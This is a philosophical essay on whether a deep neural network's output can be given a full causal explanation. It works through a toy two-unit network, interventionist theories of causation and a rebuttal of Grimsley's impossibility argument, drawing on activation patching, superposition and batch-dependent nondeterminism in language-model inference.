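# Can a Deep Neural Network Be Given a Full Causal Explanation?

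## What a full causal explanation of a neural network would be

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through many layers of simple arithmetic. It might turn the pixels of a photograph into a label, the entries on a loan application into a risk score, or a stretch of text into a guess at the next word. Engineers choose the form of the arithmetic, but they do not write the rules the network uses to distinguish a cat from a dog. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the numbers in the arithmetic, of which there can be many billions, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The finished network can be very accurate even when its builders cannot say why it gave a particular answer.

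Institutions nevertheless use such systems to make decisions about people. Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, mentions medical diagnosis, loans and predictions of whether an offender will reoffend. He argues that anyone seriously affected by such a decision should be able to understand why it came out as it did. He holds that understanding why something happened requires a true belief about at least one of its causes.

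Philosophers disagree about how far this knowledge can go. Some argue that a complete causal account of a deep network's output is impossible in principle, because nobody can know every relevant factor or hold it fixed, and because changing part of a network often leaves the output unchanged. Others reply that an explanation has to cover only the factors that make a difference to the output, or that complexity keeps people from understanding a network but doesn't rule out an explanation of it. Much of the disagreement depends on what they mean by "full" and "impossible", and on which fact about the network they want explained.

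### Units, weights and the forward pass

The basic part of a network is the unit, which holds a single number, its activation, while the network processes an input. To work out the activation of a unit, the program takes the activation of every earlier unit that feeds into it, multiplies each by a fixed number (the weight of that connection), adds up the products, and adds one more fixed number, the bias. It then passes the total through a simple function. A common choice turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones alone. For a unit h fed by earlier units g1, g2 and so on, with weights w1, w2 and so on and bias c, the rule is

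h = max(0, w1·g1 + w2·g2 + … + c).

The weights and biases are the network's parameters. After training, they stay fixed while the activations change with each input. The units form layers, each computed from earlier layers, and a network with many layers is called "deep". The max function makes depth useful, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so without the function any number of layers could do no more than one. A forward pass is one run through the layers from input to output.

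Here is a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two units, a and b:

- a = max(0, x1)
- b = max(0, x2 − a)
- s = a + b
- label = 1 if s is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise

Four of its five connections have a weight of 1. The fifth, from a to b, has a weight of −1, so a high activation of a lowers the activation of b. All the biases are zero. If each input can only be 0 or 1, there are four cases.

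| x1 | x2 | a | b | score s | label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On these inputs the network computes the logical "or". On other numbers the score comes out as the largest of x1, x2 and zero.

Each line of the network is a structural equation, meaning an equation that gives the value of one variable as a function of its direct causes. Structural equations run in one direction. In algebra, s = a + b can be rearranged into a = s − b, but in the running program, overwriting a changes s, while overwriting s with 5 leaves a unchanged. The equations also come in an order, since each variable depends only on variables that the program has already computed. A forward pass through a network of any size is a longer list of such equations. Economists and biologists have to infer their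 structural equations from data and argue about them, but anyone who has the file of a trained network already has its equations. This makes it surprising to claim that such a network resists causal explanation.

### Interventions and what-if questions

Intervening on a variable means setting it to a chosen value from outside, so that it no longer depends on its usual causes. On the input (1, 0), a is 1 and the label is 1. If we replace the equation for a with a = 0.2, then b is max(0, 0 − 0.2) = 0, the score is 0.2, and the label is 0. The label on this input therefore counterfactually depends on a, since it would have been different had a been 0.2. While a is fixed at 0.2, changing x1 no longer changes the label.

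If C causes E, then manipulating C in the right way should be a way of changing E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* calls this idea commonsensical and traces it through several twentieth-century philosophers. James Woodward (1997), in *Explanation Invariance Intervention*, made it the basis of a theory of explanation. On this theory, explaining an outcome means showing how it depends counterfactually on other things, so that someone who has the explanation can answer questions of the form "what if things had been different?" Woodward sets conditions on what counts as an intervention, chiefly that it affects the outcome only through the variable being set. The relationships cited must also be invariant, which means that they continue to hold when other things change. The lines of the small network easily meet this requirement, because the program computes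 b as max(0, x2 − a) whether a got its value from x1 or from somebody typing it in.

Woodward's approach has since become a standard tool for thinking about networks. Millière and Buckner give its core definition in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*: X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, with all other variables in the system held fixed. In the small network, a is a direct cause of s because raising a while b stays fixed raises s. a is also a direct cause of b. The input x1 is a direct cause of a alone, so changing x1 cannot change the score when a and b are held fixed.

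The definition also distinguishes an explanation from an accurate description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guide, which may describe a species' plumage perfectly without explaining anything a biologist wants to know about it. Likewise, the four-row table correctly records what the network does on every binary input, but a reader who had only the table could not work out what would happen if a were set to 0.2. A different network that computed s directly as the larger of its inputs would have the same inputs, scores and labels in its table, but it would have no unit a to intervene on.

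### Four things one might want explained

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum and whatever explains it the explanans. With neural networks, it is easy to switch explananda without noticing. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, proposes sorting explanations by which part of machine learning the explanandum and the explanans each belong to: the data, the function from inputs to outputs, the trained model that computes the function, or the training procedure. Four explananda matter most for this dispute.

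One thing to explain is a single label, such as why the input (1, 0) got label 1. This question is usually contrastive, meaning that the person asking wants to know why the label was 1 rather than 0, and Baron includes the contrast in his definition of causal understanding. Räz thinks a contrast is useful but not required. As he describes it, an open question about why someone received a prediction covers the entire history behind it, and a contrast narrows the question. An even narrower question is which inputs close to the actual one would have received the other label. For (1, 0), the answer is any input that keeps x2 at 0 and moves x1 below 0.5.

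A second explanandum is the exact score, which is far harder to explain than the label because things that make no difference to the label can change the score. On the input (0, 1), b and the score are both 1. Setting b to 0.6 lowers the score to 0.6 but leaves the label at 1. An explanation of the score therefore has to account for the difference between these two values of b, which an explanation of the label can ignore.

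Another thing to explain is the network's behaviour on all inputs. In the small network, b adds the amount by which x2 exceeds a, or nothing if x2 does not exceed a, so the sum of a and b is always the larger input when neither input is negative. This explains how the parts together produce the whole pattern, and nobody could work this out from a single forward pass.

Why training produced a network with these particular parameters is a further question. The small network was not trained, so the answer is only that its parameters were picked by hand to make a convenient example. For a real network, the answer would have to include the training examples, the order in which the procedure used them, the random starting values of the parameters, and the rule for adjusting them. An explanation of the network's behaviour would not supply this answer, because different parameters can give the same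 behaviour. In the small network, for example, doubling the weight from x1 to a and halving both weights leading out of a leaves every score exactly the same. Räz observes that most explanation tools in use neither explain the training procedure nor include it in their explanations. They take the trained model as given and are used to explain how it arrived at an output.

### The complete explanation as an old ideal

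Philosophers had already asked what a complete explanation of an ordinary event would contain, and concluded that nobody would ever have one. In *Causal Explanation*, David Lewis considers a car crash. The icy road, the bald tyre, the drunk driver and the blind corner all caused it. Each of these had its own causes, which also caused the crash, and so on back past the birth of the driver's grandmother. The chains are also dense, with further stages between the swerve and the skid, and more stages between those. The crash's causal history includes everything on which it depended, directly or step by step. Lewis took this dependence to be counterfactual, meaning that the later event would not have happened without the earlier one, but he meant his account of explanation to survive if that analysis failed.

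Lewis held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. One may name a cause, trace a causal chain, mention only the general shape of the process, or rule something out, as when someone explains an intelligence agent's presence at a sudden death by calling it a coincidence. Lewis was willing to call the strongest true proposition about the causal history "the whole explanation", though he thought it very unlikely that anyone could ever know so much or convey it. He also distinguished the act of explaining, which takes a speaker and some time, from the explanatory information itself, which can exist without anyone having put it into words. He allowed that some of this information might have no finite expression in any language.

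Peter Railton had reached a similar view by a different argument in *Probability, Explanation, and Information* (1981). He imagined an "ideal explanatory text" for each fact. For the outcome of a causal process, the text would account for every node and link in the network of causes leading up to it, describe the mechanisms in full detail, and derive the laws involved from deeper theory, all at every level of analysis. If time is infinitely divisible, the text would be infinitely long. Railton acknowledged that this sounds preposterous as a goal for science, but he argued that scientists aim only to be able, in principle, to produce any part of such a text that somebody might ask for. Actual explanations then lie on a continuum according to how much uncertainty about the ideal text they remove. For example, the explanation that a Geiger counter clicks because the rock beside it contains uranium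 removes a little of that uncertainty.

Railton wrote that a phenomenon is not completely understood so far as its explanation contains links or nodes that could not be filled in even in principle. An explanation does not have such gaps merely because it is too long to write down. The full causal explanation of any car crash would also be too long to write down, so length alone is not an objection specific to neural networks.

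A full causal history is easier to give for a network than for a car crash. Most people who ask about a forward pass would be content to trace an output back to the inputs and parameters. That history is finite, with nothing between one step and the next, and the equations list every link in it. For the small network, that takes four lines. Railton's text would also include the voltages on the chip that ran the program, and would go back through the training data to the people who wrote or photographed it. Whether an explanation is complete therefore depends on which variables it uses and how far back it goes. Lewis similarly denied that there is one right way to divide up a causal history, though he allowed that some ways are more natural than others. Single units are a natural choice for a network because the program computes them one by one, but groups of units may turn out to be a better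 one.

### What "full" can mean

Even after the boundary is settled, "full" can mean at least three things. One is that the explanation includes every variable. For label 1 on the input (1, 0), such an explanation would consist of the whole table row and all the equations, weights and biases, plus the threshold of 0.5.

A full explanation can also mean one that includes every relevant variable, where a variable is relevant if it makes a difference to the stated explanandum, alone or together with others. When x1 is 1, the label is 1 whatever the value of x2, so an explanation of why this applicant got label 1 can omit that value. How much can be omitted depends on the explanandum. For the exact score, x2 makes no difference up to a value of 1, but raising it to 2 changes the score to 2. Baron defines full causal understanding in this way. A person has it if they correctly identify all the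 causes of a model's output and take nothing else for a cause. His definition covers only input variables, so someone could fully understand a label of the small network without knowing about a or b. That seems too little for anyone asking how the network works inside.

In a third sense, a full explanation covers everything at a level a person can follow. An example is "The label is 1 because at least one of the inputs is 1," which is exactly right for binary inputs. This explanation is complete at its own level, but it doesn't describe how the network computes the label.

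Millière and Buckner consider a complete mathematical description of a language model (a network trained to predict text) as one giant composite function. They grant that somebody could in principle provide it, but judge that on its own it would be useless for explaining the model's behaviour in specific contexts. The small network can also be described this way, as s = max(0, x1) + max(0, x2 − max(0, x1)). Here their verdict seems too harsh, since a patient reader can get from that line to the point about the larger of two numbers. In a network with billions of parameters, the equations still determine the answer to every what-if question, because a computer can run them with any variable changed. But they give a reader no idea which questions are worth asking. The complaint therefore looks strongest against the every-variable list as a substitute for an account that a person can follow.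 On Lewis's view of explanatory information, it does not also show that the list is no explanation at all.

### What "impossible in principle" can mean

The strongest claim, that no full explanation exists, would be true only if something about the output had no cause or there were no fact about what its causes were. Railton gives an example from physics. If uranium decay is truly a matter of chance, even the ideal text contains no reason why one atom decayed and its twin did not, because there is none. A forward pass has no such gap, since the inputs and parameters fix each activation. Language models do usually sample the next word at random, weighted by the scores, but the sampling software is normally a deterministic routine, so its choices have causes too.

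A weaker claim is that a full explanation exists but cannot be computed. Strictly, this means that no procedure could find it, however long it ran. People often mean only that no procedure would finish in the time anyone has. A complete table of the small network's behaviour on binary inputs has four rows. With twenty binary inputs it would have 1,048,576, and each further input doubles the number. Such a table is always finite, so a procedure for filling it in exists, but with enough inputs it would take too long to run.

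An even weaker claim is that no human being could grasp the explanation. The largest version of Llama 2, a language model from 2023, has 70 billion parameters, according to Millière and Buckner. Reading them aloud at one per second would take more than two thousand years, and no one could remember them all.

If no explanation exists, none can be computed or grasped. But an explanation that nobody could grasp may still exist, and may even be stored on a computer. The limits of human minds show that there is no explanation only on the premise that an explanation must be something a person could understand. Lewis in effect rejects this premise by distinguishing explaining from explanatory information, while other philosophers accept this premise.

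The sentence "a full causal explanation is impossible" could express thirty-six different claims, because there are four things to explain, three senses of "full" and three of "impossible". Some of these claims are plainly false. For one exact score, we can list every variable in any network we can run, because running the network produces the list. Other claims are true and hardly worth disputing, such as the claim that no person could hold all the parameters of a large language model in mind. The philosophical argument must be for a claim between these extremes. The most promising one is about relevant factors: that nobody could establish, for a network of realistic size, which of its many variables made the difference.

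## The argument that a full causal explanation is impossible

Grimsley (2020) argues in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence* that deep networks are too complex for anyone to set out the causal relationships between their parts, and that causal explanations of them therefore fail. This paper is unpublished, but Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) published a related one, *Why Attention is Not Explanation*. It discusses attention, a component of language networks that gives each input word a weight, which controls how much the word contributes to later calculations. Many researchers had treated these weights as explanations. If a network rated a film review as negative and gave a heavy weight to the word "waste", they took that word to be the reason. Two teams then found that they could often change the weights drastically without changing the output.

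In the abstract of the published paper, Grimsley and colleagues claim only that causal explanations "from attention layers over text data" are impossible, while the unpublished paper makes the claim for deep networks in general. In the body of the published paper, they come closer to the general claim, writing that deep learning cannot generate causal explanations and that the depth of modern language networks prevents them. The strength of the claim also varies within the unpublished paper, where Grimsley first calls a successful causal account "likely to be impossible" and later says flatly that nobody can intervene surgically on a deep network. The general claim is the one to test here, because a result about attention alone would not rule out explaining the rest of a network.

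Both papers recommend looking for non-causal explanations instead. A standard example is the bridges of Königsberg. Nobody could walk across each of them exactly once, and the reason is a mathematical fact about how they connected the parts of the city. Grimsley thinks such explanations are more promising for networks, though he also finds problems with the existing versions.

### The argument in premises

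Both papers start from Woodward's theory of explanation, so their arguments share two premises:

1. A causal explanation of an output must show how the output counterfactually depends on other variables.
2. Only surgical interventions can establish that dependence.

From there the argument divides into three strands, which the papers do not clearly separate. One is about control:

3. To intervene surgically in a system, a researcher must be able to manipulate or hold constant all the relevant variables.
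4. Nobody can do this in a deep network, because it has too many variables and the value of each is bound up with the values of the others.
5. So nobody can establish how the output depends on the network's parts, and no causal explanation of it is possible.

Another strand is about interpretability:

6. An algorithm is interpretable only if there is a complete account of the relationships between its steps.
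7. A deep network has so many units and weights that no human could read such an account, so it is not interpretable.
8. Nobody can locate a pattern of counterfactual dependence in a system that is not interpretable, so such a system has no causal explanation.

The remaining strand is about the people who receive the explanation:

9. A causal explanation must consist of relationships that its audience could, in principle, keep track of.
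10. A modern network contains more relationships than anyone could keep track of.
11. So no causal explanation of a modern network is possible.

In the last part of the argument, Grimsley and colleagues claim only that if a successful explanation has to be one that a human can grasp, then explanation is limited to what humans can track. This point would hold even if researchers had perfect control over every variable, so it needs a separate answer. The part about control is more surprising, because a network is a computer program and programmers can change any number in it.

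### What makes an intervention surgical

Woodward developed his conditions on interventions partly with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them, they define an intervention I on a variable X with respect to a possible effect Y:

- I alone sets the value of X, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes.
- I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
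- Nothing that causes I affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- I leaves every other cause of Y unchanged, except those on the path that runs from I through X to Y.

A drug trial can easily break the second condition. Giving a patient a pill may also give them hope, which may help even if the drug does nothing. An experimenter would break the third condition by always setting a barometer's needle by hand to match the air pressure. Low readings would still go with storms, although moving the needle has no effect on the weather.

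The conditions allow for total and direct causes. X is a total cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y. As before, X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while every other variable is held fixed, including any between X and Y.

A change to a direct cause can have no total effect, as in the small network. On the input (0, 1), a is 0, b is 1 and the score is 1. If we overwrite a with 1, b drops to 0 and the score stays at 1, because a raises the score directly and lowers it by the same amount through b. If we make the same change but keep b at 1, the score rises to 2, so a is a direct cause of the score. Setting a to 2 does have a total effect, because it raises the score to 2 even when b is free to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a system in which the effects along the two routes cancel for every value of X, so that X is a direct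 cause of Y but not a total cause of it.

The opposite can happen too. The input x1 is only an indirect cause of the score, but when the input is (0, 0), changing x1 to 1 raises the score from 0 to 1, so x1 is a total cause.

### The diagram in which D reaches H indirectly

Grimsley and colleagues support their claim about control with two diagrams. In the simpler one, A causes B and C, and B also causes C. They say that a surgical intervention must hold B constant to explain how A is related to C. The other diagram has five variables, D to H, and D can affect H only through other variables. If a researcher holds all of those constant, changing D cannot change H. They conclude that no surgical intervention can explain the relationship between D and H, and that such systems resist causal explanation even with a handful of variables.

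This conclusion doesn't follow, because an intervention on D does not require holding the variables between D and H constant. Woodward's fourth condition exempts those variables. Holding them constant is part of the test for a *direct* cause, and the diagram shows that D fails this test. But D can still be a total cause of H, as x1 is a total cause of the score in the small network.

An example in the unpublished paper helps to show what went wrong. Grimsley rightly points out that a study of diet and lifespan has to control for income, because richer people may eat differently and also live longer for other reasons. But the same study should not control for cholesterol if diet affects lifespan by changing cholesterol, because that would hide part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. If explanation required holding every intermediate variable constant, almost nothing would count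 as explained by its causes. Pressing a light switch, for instance, would not explain why the lamp came on, because the switch works through the current.

Even if a complete explanation must include every step between D and H, as the authors might reply, researchers can supply those steps by testing the arrows one at a time. For each arrow, they change the variable at its tail and check whether the variable at its head changes, while holding all the others constant. A long chain takes many such tests, but each involves only one direct relationship.

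### Overwriting an activation

A trained network runs as software, so a researcher who has the file can pause it after any layer while it processes an input, read any unit's activation, replace it with another number and let the program continue. This counts against the claim that nobody can hold all the variables in a real network fixed. Millière and Buckner note that full access to the architecture and weights of these networks gives us far more control over them than neuroscientists have over brains.

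One common method is activation patching. A researcher runs a language model on "The capital of France is" and stores its activations. The researcher then runs the model twice on "The capital of Germany is", the second time replacing one component's activation with the stored value from the France prompt. If the answer changes from "Berlin" to "Paris", that component carried information that affected the answer.

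Overwriting an activation this way meets Woodward's conditions about as well as any real procedure could. The new number replaces whatever the earlier layers computed, so the unit no longer depends on its usual causes. The command changes one location in memory and can affect the output only through that location. Both runs use the same input, so the researcher's choice of a new value cannot be correlated with some other difference between them. The parameters and all the activations that do not depend on the overwritten one stay the same. This assumes that the machine does the rest of the arithmetic the same way both times, which is not always true.

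Grimsley argues that researchers probably cannot intervene surgically on any one node, because they cannot disentangle its value from the values of all the others. A node's value does depend on many other nodes during an ordinary forward pass, but an intervention is meant to remove that dependence, and overwriting the value does so. The node still influences later nodes, and the researcher wants to observe that influence.

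The two papers also disagree about whether the attention experiments were surgical. The unpublished paper accepts that Jain and Wallace (2019) and Serrano and Smith (2019), who altered attention weights, showed that surgical intervention on attention is possible. It denies only that anyone could do the same elsewhere in the network. In the published paper, Grimsley and colleagues argue that these interventions were not surgical because the teams held only some variables constant. Yet they also report Wiegreffe and Pinter's (2019) criticism that the results came partly from holding the rest of the model fixed. If so, the intervention was surgical in the respect that matters. The criticism raises a reasonable worry that training might never produce a network with those altered weights alongside those earlier layers. That might limit what the experiments reveal about normally trained networks,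 but an intervention can be surgical without producing a state that would have arisen normally.

Grimsley and colleagues conclude that either Woodward's theory does not apply to attention, or it does and nobody can establish a causal link between attention and output. A third option seems right to me, which is that the theory applies and researchers can carry out the interventions it calls for.

There can be causal facts about a system even if no one can carry out the interventions that would reveal them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the claim that the moon's gravity causes the tides. There may be no physically possible way to change the moon's pull without also disturbing the tides by another route, such as the gravity of whatever object moved the moon. Woodward holds that the causal claim is still legitimate, because we can use Newtonian theory to work out what would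 happen to the tides if only the moon's pull changed. We can likewise use a network's equations to work out the effect of any change to a unit, and anyone with the network's file can also make the change and check the result.

Outsiders often lack access to the model itself. Someone who has been refused a loan cannot overwrite activations in the lender's model, and users of a commercial language model usually see only the text it produces. This is a serious practical obstacle, but a lender could remove it by giving an auditor access. It therefore doesn't show that explanation is impossible in principle.

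### Unknown features and unknown history

A researcher may be able to change every unit in a network without knowing which changes are informative. Millière and Buckner explain that a network often represents a feature (a property of its input, such as whether a noun is singular or plural) as a pattern across many units. One unit may contribute to several features. Because the patterns can overlap, a network can represent more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition. So a researcher with a complete record of the activations may still not know which features the network uses or where they are.

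The problem of surgical intervention is harder to dismiss for features than for individual units. Suppose a researcher decides that a + b in the small network represents the feature "size of the largest input", and wants to set this feature to 0.6. She could set a to 0.6 and b to 0, a to 0 and b to 0.6, or both to 0.3. All three give the same score. But if the network had a second output that depended on a − b, they would affect it differently, and she could mistake an effect of a − b for an effect of the feature. Her intervention on the feature would therefore not be surgical, even though she had intervened surgically on each unit.

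One method of reducing this risk, which Millière and Buckner describe, is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's activations, to distinguish singular from plural nouns. The researcher then removes the part of the activations that the probe relied on, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats the process. If the network then does worse at tasks that require grammatical number, it was probably using that information. But the probes detect only linear patterns, so the procedure may miss information stored in other ways. I think this is the strongest surviving version of the claim about control. It shows that explanations in terms of features can be wrong in ways that are hard to detect, but not that nobody could find a correct one. It also does not affect explanations in terms of units.

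The history of a network's training can also be unknown. Developers may not have kept all the data, or may not release it, and even a full record of the data and the random starting values can omit something that affected the result. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites three studies of networks trained repeatedly, in which small differences in how the machine carried out the calculations made the results vary about as much as changing the random seed, the number that fixes the software's random choices. Explaining why training produced these parameters may therefore require facts about the hardware and software that nobody recorded. Explaining the network's output on a given input is a separate task, because once the parameters are fixed, their history makes no further difference to the output. Two networks with identical parameters compute the same function however they were trained.

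### Unknown conditions outside the network

An instructive case of an unknown factor comes from ordinary use of language models, which often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word) is. At zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time.

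*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, investigates why a language model can give different outputs to the same prompt even at temperature zero. The researchers ran one prompt 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different completions, according to a summary of the same title on OpenAI's community forum.

The answer involves rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. In the forum summary's example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20 gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it first subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Many people had assumed that the order varied because graphics chips do many calculations at once and these finish in an unpredictable order. The researchers rejected this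 explanation, saying in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes that a typical forward pass usually contains no operation that would let finishing order affect a sum.

The load on a server can change a model's answer to a prompt. The server groups requests from different users into batches, which vary in size with the number of requests arriving. The small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, called kernels, may split up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different token scores at busy and quiet moments. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, that small difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on that choice. In such a case, the number of other people using the service is one cause of the answer. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a forward pass can be deterministic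 for a given batch and still depend on which batch the request lands in.

The researchers then removed this factor by writing kernels for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical. Holding the suspected cause fixed was itself an intervention, and it removed the variation in the output.

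The fix makes models slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of 61.5% for the original post's version and an average of 34.35% for its own version in SGLang, a program for running language models. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that this slowdown may be why people mostly use deterministic inference for debugging and verification rather than for serving customers.

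Prefix caching, in which a server saves its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it later, can change the arithmetic in the same way as a different batch size, because it changes how many tokens the model processes in one pass. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports an experiment on prefix caching that sent each request alone, so that other users' requests could not affect it. The paper also points out that SGLang's developers measured the speed of their deterministic mode with the cache switched off, so the published slowdown does not account for caching.

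These findings show that the inputs and parameters determine every activation in a forward pass only if the order and precision of the arithmetic are also fixed. An explanation of one exact score from a large model would have to include these details, but they usually wouldn't change a label that wins by a wide margin.

This supports one part of the argument that explanation is impossible, the worry about unknown variables. People who used these models every day did not know one cause of the answers they got, and many believed a wrong explanation. No one can prove that a list of relevant conditions is complete, either. Getting the same output on every repeat is good evidence that nothing important varied between the runs, but it can't reveal a condition that stayed the same throughout, such as the type of chip.

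But experimental scientists normally cannot rule out every unknown factor. A chemist cannot prove that no unknown impurity affected a reaction, and we don't conclude that chemical reactions have no causal explanation. The networks are easier to examine than most chemical samples, because engineers built the whole system and can inspect each layer. In this case the overlooked factor was an ordinary variable, and the researchers found a way to hold it fixed. To show that explanation is impossible *in principle*, the argument would need a relevant factor that nobody could ever find or control, and neither paper identifies one.

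### From "non-interpretable" to "non-explainable"

Grimsley also argues for his conclusion from the definition of non-interpretability. He says it follows directly from this definition that a network that is not interpretable cannot be explained in causal terms. This argument does not depend on what researchers can hold fixed, and if it were correct, no experiment could count against it.

The problem is that he uses more than one definition of "interpretable". At the start of the paper, an algorithm is interpretable if a complete account of the relationships between its steps *exists*. By that standard every network we can run is interpretable, since its program and parameters are such an account. But he calls deep networks non-interpretable because humans cannot parse so many nodes and weights. Later he says that a non-interpretable system is one in which nobody can establish a pattern of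 counterfactual dependence, and he describes such a system as a black box whose inner workings are unknown.

The argument treats being unable to read through a billion weights as equivalent to being unable to establish how the output depends on a particular unit. The second does not follow from the first, because a researcher can overwrite the unit and observe how the output changes. If "non-interpretable" instead means that nobody can establish any such dependence, the step to "non-explainable" is valid, but then someone has to show that deep networks are non-interpretable in this stronger sense. Their size alone does not show this, and the definition cannot, because whether anyone can establish such a dependence is the question in dispute.

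Even a real black box allows some causal explanation. Doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain long before anyone understood how it worked. Similarly, an auditor with no access to a lender's model could submit the same application twice with only the income changed. If the decision changed, the auditor would learn that income was a total cause of it. This explanation would be far from full, since it would leave out everything between the application and the decision, but it would be a true causal explanation of the kind that Grimsley says a non-interpretable system cannot have.

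His conclusion would follow if an explanation had to be readable by a human from beginning to end. This requirement is close to the premise about tracking. It is a claim about what explanations are for, and the definition of "interpretable" gives us no reason to accept it.

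## The reply that only factors relevant to the output need explaining

Grimsley's argument about control shifts from all the *relevant* variables to all the variables. The difference matters because a network with billions of variables may contain only a few that affect a given output, so we can't infer the number of relevant variables from the total.

One reply is that an explanation is complete when it contains every factor that makes a difference to the stated explanandum, alone or together with others, and that leaving out everything else is not a defect. How good this reply is depends on what "making a difference" means.

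### Deleting what the outcome does not need

The philosopher Michael Strevens gives a detailed answer in *Depth* (2008). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes his method, we start by listing all the causal influences on an event, however slight, as premises from which it follows that the event occurred. The deduction has to run from causes to effects, as the causal process does. Then we delete premises, or replace them with weaker ones, for as long as the event still follows. The premises that remain are the explanation. If the event is the shattering of a window, most of the physical detail can go, because it affects how the window shatters but not whether it does.

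Removing a premise leaves open whether it is true, which is different from denying it. In *Mackie Remixed*, Strevens (2007) gives the example of a prince who breaks a jar by throwing a cannonball at it. Removing gravity from the premises leaves its strength open rather than supposing that there is none. Gravity might then be so strong that the ball hits the ground before it reaches the jar. The remaining premises no longer entail that the jar breaks, so gravity is relevant.

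This makes Strevens's test stricter than ablation, in which a researcher replaces a unit's activation with zero or another neutral value. In the small network from the start of this report, the input (0, 0) gives a = 0 and label 0. Setting a to zero changes nothing, since it is already zero. But a is still relevant to this label under Strevens's test, because if we leave its value open, it might be 0.8, which would make the label 1.

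Which factors are relevant also depends on how finely we describe the event. Strevens imagines a poisoned sultan and a bulky courtier whose gravitational pull very slightly alters the paths of the molecules in the reaction that kills the sultan. The pull affects the exact physical details of the death, but not whether the sultan dies. If we always had to explain events in full physical detail, nearly everything would be relevant and the reply would not help.

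Some philosophers doubt that a shorter explanation is ever better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elliott Sober argues that we can always add lower-level detail without harming an explanation, and that at worst the added detail explains too much. The reply does not depend on whether he is right, because it requires only that leaving out irrelevant detail does no harm. And if Sober is right that the most detailed explanation is the best one, that hardly supports the view that a network has no causal explanation at all.

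### Completeness relative to a contrast

Philosophers of biology came to a similar position through a dispute about nerve cells. The Hodgkin-Huxley model describes the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. It includes channels in the cell's membrane but does not specify the molecular mechanisms that open and close them. Carl Craver called it a "mechanism sketch" for this reason. Critics replied that leaving out detail can improve an explanation, or at least make it no worse.

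Craver's own standard already contained this reply, since in 2007 he asked that a good explanation describe "all and only" the relevant components of a mechanism (quoted in Baumgartner and Casini 2025, *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*). Craver and David Kaplan developed this in *Are More Details Better?* (2020), where they deny that more details always make an explanation better and defend only "more relevant details". On their definition of completeness, which Kohar quotes in *mechanistic explanatory texts*, the complete mechanism for a contrast, P versus P′, is the set of all and only the factors relevant to that contrast. By "relevant" they mean constitutively relevant, which concerns how the parts of a system, such as the units of a network, make up the behaviour of the whole.

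On this definition, whether the Hodgkin-Huxley model is complete depends on which contrast it is meant to explain. The molecular structure of the channels might be irrelevant to why a cell fired rather than stayed silent, but relevant to why the pulse lasted one millisecond rather than two.

The same goes for a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. Suppose it labels one "cat". The shape of the ears might make the difference between "cat" and "dog", while fur makes the difference between "cat" and "truck". Each contrast has its own complete explanation. Someone who asks why the label was "cat", with no contrast in mind, is in effect asking 999 questions, so the answer may be long.

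Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, deny that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts, just as Lewis denied that there is one right way to divide up a causal history. Researchers may treat something as a single component in one explanation and break it down further in another, depending on what they want to know. Relevance still isn't a matter of taste, because once someone has fixed what is to be explained, the variables and their possible values, the network's equations determine which variables make a difference.

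### A score with 1,000 terms

Suppose the last step of a network adds up 1,000 terms, each an activation multiplied by a weight. The label is 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. Three of the terms are 2, −1 and 1.5, which add up to 2.5. The other 997 can be positive or negative, but each has a maximum size. The table compares two values for this maximum.

| Maximum size of each small term | Maximum combined effect | Possible scores | Can the small terms change the label? |
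| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.997 | 1.503 to 3.497 | No |
| 0.01 | 9.97 | −7.47 to 12.47 | Yes |

If each small term has a maximum size of 0.001, the label is 1 whatever their values. A complete explanation is that the three large terms add up to 2.5 and the others cannot take away more than 0.997. Strevens allows us to weaken this further and say only that the large terms add up to more than 0.997. The explanation can leave out the values of the small terms but must include their maximum size, because the label would not follow if they could be any size.

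The term −1 also belongs in the explanation, even though it counts against label 1. If it had been −5, the label would have been 0.

Someone who treated all the small terms as zero would describe the network inaccurately but still correctly predict the label it outputs. Similarly, scientists explain Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, with a model whose molecules never collide. Strevens points out in *Depth* that collisions make no difference to whether a gas conforms to the law.

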